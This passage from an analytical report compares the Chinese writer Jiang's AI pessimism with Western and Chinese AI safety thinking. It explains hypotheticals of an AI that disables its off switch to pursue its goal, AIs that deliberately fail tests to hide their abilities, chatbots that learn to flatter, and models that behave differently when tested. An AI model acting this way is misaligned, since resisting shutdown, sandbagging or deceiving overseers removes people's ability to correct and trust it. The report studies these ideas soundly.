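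Later a *Wenhui* reporter asked Lin why the good from science should outweigh the bad. Lin answered that humanity had invented weapons of mass destruction and was still here. Lin also argued that past extinctions were caused by changes in the environment, not by any species, so humans were unlikely to wipe themselves out. But humans have driven many species extinct, including the dodo. And humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about the danger of a machine that nobody has built yet.

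### Wei's limit at consciousness

Wei was more willing than Lin to accept a limit. Wei called the existing legislation on cloning a good model and said that perhaps AI should have some too. Researchers who imitate the brain had moved from calculation to reasoning and then to memory, and Wei said they might have to slow or stop when they reached human consciousness. The cloning law is also a fair counterexample to Lin's claim that fear never holds society back, because fear did hold back cloning.

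Wei drew this limit from two films. In *I, Robot*, a company wants to destroy the one robot that has developed self-awareness and dreams. In *A.I.*, as Wei retold it, a robot boy who cannot age outlives his human parents and sinks himself in the sea out of grief. As Wei told them, the problem in these stories is mostly that a conscious machine suffers or that people become attached to it. Jiang feared what machines would do to people, and a ban on conscious machines would protect people only if unconscious ones were safe.

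It would also be difficult to know when to stop. Wei told a member of the audience that consciousness arises from the brain as a whole, and that the usual scientific method of taking things apart may be unable to explain it. A researcher who cannot explain consciousness may well produce it without noticing. Jiang added that a malicious AI might hide its abilities, which would make any limit even harder to enforce. Lin disagreed with the limit and expected conscious robots to become a major research direction, with every country investing heavily.

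Yu, the other humanities scholar, sided only partly with Jiang. An engineer asked about the historian Yuval Noah Harari's prediction that inorganic beings would replace organic ones. Yu answered that Harari contradicted himself, because Harari held that machines have intelligence without consciousness, while replacing humanity would require consciousness. Yu trusted future humans not to let their creations end them. Like Wei, Yu treated consciousness as the decisive threshold, but Jiang's argument about jobs does not depend on machines becoming conscious.

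### The bomb and the tiger

Jiang accepted Lin's point about other countries. "Indeed, if we don't do it, others will," he said, and turned to Einstein's change of mind about the atomic bomb. He then mentioned his new book, *今天让科学做什么*, which divides science and technology into four types. He described two of them, controversial work that is unnecessary and controversial work that has to be done for now, and put AI in the second.

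No text of the book has been found, so the other two types are guesswork. If Jiang sorted technologies by whether they are controversial and whether they are necessary, the remaining types would both be uncontroversial, one necessary and the other unnecessary.

His example of necessity was military AI, which he said Americans were now keenest on, as they had once been on the bomb. He said that if China developed it too, it should do so in the same frame of mind as when it built "two bombs and one satellite", the usual name for the programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite by 1970. He had just mentioned Einstein's regrets, so he seems to have meant that China should build the weapon reluctantly, because rivals have it. But in China the phrase usually stands for patriotic sacrifice and national achievement, and some of the 300 listeners could easily have taken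 it as a call to work harder.

Taken literally, this is consistent with Jiang's proposal to stop technologies at the source. He said that *some* technologies should be stopped, and he may have had in mind only those that are controversial and unnecessary. But then the proposal does not apply to AI, which he was discussing when he made it. It also becomes puzzling that, just after telling Lin that China had no choice, he asked Wei whether it was wise to raise a tiger.

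A more generous interpretation is that Jiang was talking about two different decisions, one that countries make together and one that each makes alone. Suppose two countries would both prefer that neither had military AI, but each fears being the only one without it. Each then builds it, and both end up with something neither wanted. It is consistent to say that they ought to stop together and that neither can safely stop alone. Einstein's later declaration fits this interpretation, since it addressed governments jointly. But Jiang's account includes no way for countries to reach the point where they can stop together, such as a treaty or a means of checking that the other side has kept it, so "for now" could last indefinitely.

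A difference between AI and nuclear weapons also weakens Jiang's concession. A government can own a nuclear weapon for decades without using it, and rivals may hold back because it exists. If Jiang is right that AI may escape control, a country that builds it for protection also endangers itself, even if no enemy ever attacks. The more seriously one takes his warning, the weaker the argument for building AI because of other countries becomes. This would have been a stronger answer to Lin than agreeing.

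Jiang calls himself a technological pessimist, but his demands were modest. He did not name any kind of AI that China should refuse to develop, and he accepted military AI as a necessity. He asked local governments not to encourage one use of industrial robots.

### After ChatGPT

Jiang's position shifted somewhat between 2015 and 2017. He still ranked AI with biotechnology as the greatest danger, but his argument about jobs was new, as was his admission that China had to continue. It is unknown whether ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made him more or less afraid of AI, because the only later remarks found so far are about literature. He made them at the Shanghai Book Fair on 19 August 2023, in a discussion of whether ChatGPT would affect science fiction writing. He said that ideas are the soul of science fiction, 文汇报 reported. He also wanted a story to give readers a spectacle, meaning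 a rare feat of imagination, and could forgive a weak plot but not bad prose.

By then, at least one Chinese AI scientist had moved closer to the concern Jiang had pressed on Wei. Zeng Yi, who works at the same institute as Wang and Yi, signed the open letter of March 2023, which asked for a pause of at least six months. In an interview with 沈 (2023), Zeng said that generative models were developing so quickly that a potential risk could become a real one within weeks. Zeng also said that companies were all rushing into large models and few talked about preventing the risks. Zeng thought the challenge from AI might be more urgent than climate change.

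Zeng was not replying to Jiang, and a pause differs from stopping at the source because work later resumes. But if all laboratories paused, no country would fall behind, so Lin's objection would not apply. Zeng doubted that six months would be long enough to think through the risks and guard against them, but considered a six-month pause much better than no preparation.

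## How does Jiang's framing differ from Western AI safety work?

Jiang and most Western AI safety researchers fear that people may lose control of advanced AI, but they give different reasons why a machine would do harm, and for a long time they also wanted different remedies. Hawking, Musk and Gates said little about either the reasons or the remedies in their famous warnings. After quoting all three in his Scientific American column, Michael Shermer had to turn to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI safety researcher, for an account of how the catastrophe might unfold. Yudkowsky (2006) gave it in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a draft book chapter that also exists in Chinese. No known text by Jiang mentions the chapter.

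### Ill intent and the wrong objective

On the Shanghai panel in 2017, Jiang warned of mass unemployment and of an AI that is 心怀不轨 (roughly, "harbouring evil designs"), but he did not explain how a machine would come to have such designs.

Yudkowsky thinks an argument about what an AI will do fails unless it explains why the AI would want to do it. He writes that a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but the future will be full of giant cheesecakes only if the superintelligence wants to bake them. One of his examples of this "giant cheesecake fallacy" is the argument that nobody should build a powerful AI because it could exterminate humanity. This argument leaves out the step where the AI decides to do so. Optimists who expect AI to cure diseases make the same mistake.

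People tend to imagine that an AI would have a mind like their own. Yudkowsky cites an experiment by Barrett and Keil, whose subjects said that God can attend to many things at once, yet retold stories as if God dealt with one thing at a time. Other subjects did the same, less strongly, with an imaginary supercomputer called Uncomp. Yudkowsky argues that this habit misleads people about AI, because two AI designs could differ more than a person differs from a petunia. If so, there is no reason to expect a machine to be either malicious or kind.

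Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the idea of spontaneously evil machines "just silly" in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016). He fears an AI that becomes extremely good at achieving something other than what people want. He quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

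Yudkowsky illustrates how this could go wrong using Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal that machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces and voices, and then promote it. While such a machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Once it can build things molecule by molecule, it might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, if it has learned to count those as happiness too. In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, Wong (2026) gives a more everyday example, a chatbot that is rewarded when a device detects that its user is happy, and so learns to flatter. Neither machine needs ill intent to go wrong, or the consciousness that Wei Hui and Yu Hai treated as the decisive threshold.

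A wrong objective would matter less if people could always switch the machine off. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that AIs with very different goals share subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Bostrom named the thesis, which is central to his argument in *Superintelligence*. Russell illustrates it with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee.

Suppose the robot succeeds 95% of the time if nobody interferes, and there is a 10% chance that somebody switches it off on the way. With a working switch, its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. If it disables the switch first, the chance is 95%. More generally, if *s* is its chance of success when left running and *q* is the chance of a shutdown, disabling the switch raises its chance of success from (1 − *q*)*s* to *s*, unless *s* or *q* is zero. The comparison doesn't depend on the goal being coffee, so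 a robot seeking a cure for cancer would reach the same conclusion. Money and computing power also raise *s* for many goals, which is why Bostrom expects an AI to seek them.

The calculation assumes that the robot understands its switch, can plan around it and pursues only its goal. It also assumes that disabling the switch does not lower the robot's chance of success. If disabling it took so long that this chance fell to 85%, the robot would leave the switch alone. A system that pursues no goals does not make this comparison, so Yann LeCun's distinction between intelligence and autonomy matters. But companies now build AI agents to pursue goals with little supervision, so the distinction is less reassuring than it was in 2015.

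Lin Longnian, not Jiang, gave the Shanghai audience an argument close to this one. In the discussion with the audience that 文汇报 printed, Lin said that if people made a conscious robot and gave it the goal of keeping its body alive, it would do everything it could to survive. Russell's robot needs no such goal, because it works out for itself that it cannot fetch coffee if it is dead. Its makers therefore could not remove the danger by leaving out a survival instinct.

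At a recent event, Yan Hongxiu, a professor in the School of Marxism at Jiang's own university, listed instrumental convergence among four ways alignment can fail, according to Fudan University. Another speaker, Rhee, thought fears of superintelligence were mistaken because goals come from a being's lived experience, not from abstract programming. But a chess program plays to win without having had any experiences, and Russell's argument requires only a goal of that kind.

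Jiang's argument about unemployment applies even to perfectly aligned AI, because machines that did exactly what their owners wanted could still leave most people without work. Some Western researchers now share this concern. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could lose their influence even if no AI seized power, because governments and companies that no longer need people's labour would have less reason to serve them. Their account explains better than Jiang's how lost jobs could lead to a permanent disaster.

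### Prevention or safe design

Jiang wanted to stop some technologies at the source, whereas alignment researchers have mostly expected advanced AI to arrive and tried to make it safe. In 2006 Yudkowsky called the aim "Friendly AI" and considered every other defence secondary, since a machine cleverer than its makers would get around their safeguards if its goals led it to. He also answered the objection that such a machine would rewrite its own goals. He argued that an AI with good goals would have reason to keep them, just as he would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder because he does not now want people to die. But its makers would have to get those goals right before it became powerful, because afterwards it might resist correction.

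Russell proposes that a machine's only purpose should be to realise human values, and that it should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them by watching what people choose. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason not to disable its off switch. For example, a robot might estimate a 60% chance that coffee would benefit its owner, a gain of 10 points, and a 40% chance that it would make her ill, a loss of 10. If the robot serves the coffee regardless, its expected score is 6 − 4 = 2 points. If it lets her switch it off, and she does so exactly when coffee would make her ill, it avoids the loss and its expected score is 6.

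The benefit shrinks as the robot grows more certain or if its owner makes mistakes. If she makes the right decision only 60% of the time, the robot's expected score is 3.6 − 1.6 = 2 points, and the switch gives it no benefit. Russell admits that people are irrational and inconsistent, and that their values conflict. He still thinks the problem can be solved, partly because companies have a strong incentive to solve it, since a domestic robot that cooked the cat for dinner would put its whole industry out of business. That incentive works for faults customers can see, but it would do much less to prevent a machine from behaving well until it was too powerful to stop.

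In 2006 Yudkowsky would not support legal limits on the use of supercomputers for AI research, because he doubted they would help and expected the whole field to resist them. He wrote that governments can control plutonium, but that computers are already in watches and dishwashers. He also doubted that the best scientists would need supercomputers.

By 2023 he was asking for a complete, global moratorium on AI development. Horizons (2023) remarked that this went much further than the six-month pause in that year's open letter. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international halt to the race towards superintelligence. Part of his old objection no longer holds, since developers train the leading models in huge data centres of specialised chips, which are relatively easy for governments to find. Russell has also changed his position. In October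 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

The contrast over remedies was therefore much clearer in 2015 than it is now. Yudkowsky and Soares are more consistent about stopping AI at the source than Jiang was in 2017, when he accepted military AI as a necessity. A worldwide halt would also answer Lin's objection about other countries, though it is still very hard to see how governments would agree to one.

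### History, fiction and tests

Jiang argues mainly from history and science fiction, and Western writers use history too. Russell, for example, recalls that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. This episode supports Jiang's claim that nobody can predict a breakthrough.

Yudkowsky argues that AI progress could suddenly speed up, and compares it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces an average of 0.9994 new ones, the reaction dies out. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the intensity doubled in two minutes, or roughly 1,200 generations. The physicists had added material slowly and steadily, but a tiny change in this average produced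 an entirely different result. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold. The analogy shows that slow research can have sudden results, but it doesn't show that AI has such a threshold.

He is much more suspicious of fiction than Jiang is. A story needs an enemy that the hero can just about defeat, as David defeats Goliath, but a real superintelligence might be as far above humans as Goliath is above a fruit fly. The philosopher Xu adds that films about AI have indirectly won the field more support from business and government, which complicates Jiang's view of science fiction as a way of questioning research. Like Jiang, Zeng, Guan and colleagues take novels seriously. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, they summarise six, including *Robopocalypse*, and say that such fiction offers valuable insights into where to set limits on AI.

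Since then, researchers have been able to test the machines themselves, which neither Jiang in 2017 nor Yudkowsky in 2006 could usefully do. One of Jiang's remarks suggests why such tests might mislead. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jiang said in the debate that 文汇报 printed that AIs with evil designs might secretly agree to fail it so as not to alarm anybody. Bostrom had described a similar trick in *Superintelligence*, where an AI deliberately fails some harder tests until it is strong enough to act openly. There is no evidence that Jiang took the idea from him.

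In 2025 and 2026 researchers reported that advanced models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, and that some then behave differently. This supports part of what Jiang said, since a test may not show how a system will act elsewhere. It does not show that models have evil designs or a secret agreement, and a model can notice a test without trying to cheat. Machines have not held back on the Turing test itself, as GPT-4 passed a version of it in an experiment cited by Zeng and colleagues.

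If Jiang replied that GPT-4 was not one of the malicious machines, no result could count against him, because a machine that passes would be harmless and a machine that fails may be either stupid or cunning. His remark is more convincing without the malice. Even if the coffee robot's only goal were to deliver the coffee, it would have a reason to score low if it predicted that engineers would shut down any machine with a high score.

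### Forbidden knowledge

Jiang's pessimism about AI is part of a broader criticism of people who think science can do no wrong. Russell and Yudkowsky hardly discuss that belief. They treat the danger as a very difficult design problem, and in 2006 Yudkowsky was quite confident in human ingenuity. He thought that calling Friendly AI impossible before anyone had worked on it properly was an insult to human talent, and noted that people had once called flying machines and trips to the Moon impossible too. Jiang would presumably ask whether people should do everything they are capable of.

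A closer parallel to Jiang is Liu Yidong, who works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute for the History of Natural Sciences. In 1999 Liu introduced the term 致毁知识, "knowledge that leads to ruin", for the core knowledge behind weapons and other products that could cause devastation. Nuclear fission and gene editing are examples. Whether the term applies depends on how much damage the knowledge could do, and it does not imply that the knowledge is bad in itself.

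Liu Yidong (刘, 2020) argues in *科技重大风险与人类安全危机* that dangerous knowledge only accumulates, because governments can destroy nuclear weapons but not the knowledge of how to make them. He adds that knowledge tends to get used, especially when rivals might use it first. He also argues that the benefits of the most powerful technologies cannot cancel out their harms, since nuclear medicine, however good, does not make up for a nuclear war. He concludes that anyone who accepts forbidden zones in technology must also accept them in science, and that control has to begin at the source. Jiang used almost the same words about the source in 2017, but there is no evidence that either man borrowed them from the other.

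Liu Yidong is more specific than Jiang about why ordinary controls fail. Laws differ between countries, so an American team went to Mexico to produce a baby with three genetic parents, using a technique banned at home. Also, by the time anyone can tell that a line of research is dangerous, it is too late to stop it. Liu Yidong proposes uniform world laws and licences for scientists in risky fields, including strong AI, with a permanent ban for those who break the rules. Publishers and websites would delete results in these fields that carried no code tracing them to a licensed author. These measures require the worldwide enforcement that Liu Yidong says is missing, and a strict system would also make it harder to publish warnings about a danger.

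Liu Yidong praises the concepts in Bostrom's work on existential risk but criticises the policies that came out of Bostrom's institute. A 2017 report by Bostrom's team recommended more international cooperation, and Liu Yidong objects that it never questioned the Western economic model, in which competition and quick profit drive research. The criticism is fair, but Lin's reply to Jiang had used the same logic of competition to defend Chinese research.

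Liu Yidong also argues that a mistake by the optimists would be worse than one by the pessimists, because there might be no chance to correct it, while the pessimists' mistake would only delay science. This is a good argument for caution, though delay could do more harm than Liu suggests. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2006 that AI might be a powerful remedy for other existential risks. Zeng and colleagues sketch a scenario in which a worldwide halt to AI leads to stagnation, worse climate change and eventually collapse. They present it only to define a type of risk and do not claim that it is likely.

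### Loss of control in the Chinese debate

Leading Chinese scientists now discuss loss of control over AI openly, mostly in the terms of alignment research. None of the sources found for this report credits Jiang with influencing them.

Jiang wrote in 科技导报 (2015) that AI would begin to escape control only once it became strong AI, but not all Chinese scientists share this view. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines came close to human intelligence, but had already lost it while machines were still rudimentary. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes the remark and explains that Zhang meant neural networks, whose behaviour is hard to control or explain. This loss of control is milder than the kind Jiang described, because a program can be unreliable without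 resisting its operators.

In 2015, the year of Jiang's first known warning, Huang Tiejun of Peking University wrote far more hopefully than Jiang about machines surpassing the human brain. He thought a "super brain" might be less narrow-minded than people, though he said it could be an angel or a devil. Huang signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, but has since said that the answer to a sharper spear is a stronger shield. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate. According to Logogram, his laboratory does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities, so such testing is no longer only Western.

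Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, discussed the risks of AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. According to Jin (2025), in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, he noted that several experts expect AI to become smarter than humans and hard to control, and said that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. Yao was not a pessimist in Jiang's sense, because he expected people everywhere to live better if governments managed safety well.

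Zeng Yi comes closer to Jiang. He and his colleagues distinguish a hopeful approach, which tries to give AI human values, from a preventive one, which starts from distrust and sets limits that should hold even if alignment fails. They want both. They cite Bostrom and Russell, and list Musk, Gates and Hawking among people who think the risk deserves more attention. But they report the view that proposals to give up the technology altogether have proved unfeasible, and prefer to forbid particular actions. They build on five "red lines" that Chinese and Western scientists agreed in Beijing in 2024. One forbids AI systems to seek power, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts they might. Another covers deception, which Jiang had worried about in his remark on the Turing test.

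At the end of April 2026, Zeng and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, joined a panel on existential risk at the US Capitol by video, at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders. According to I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), Xue called international efforts fragmented and blamed uncertainty about the risks, governance that moves more slowly than the technology, and rivalry between the major AI countries. He said China tries to balance innovation and safety, acts quickly even if its rules have gaps, and avoids heavy punishment where a nudge may work, an approach far from stopping AI at the source.

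Xue answered the objection that had led Jiang to concede so much to Lin in 2017. "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe," he told Sanders, and he proposed that China and the United States develop safety standards and emergency protocols together. Two weeks later, after a summit in Beijing, President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", as Wong notes. A commentary from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, CISS (2025), had described how experts usually agree on the risks and sign declarations, only for fierce competition to resume as soon as the panels end.
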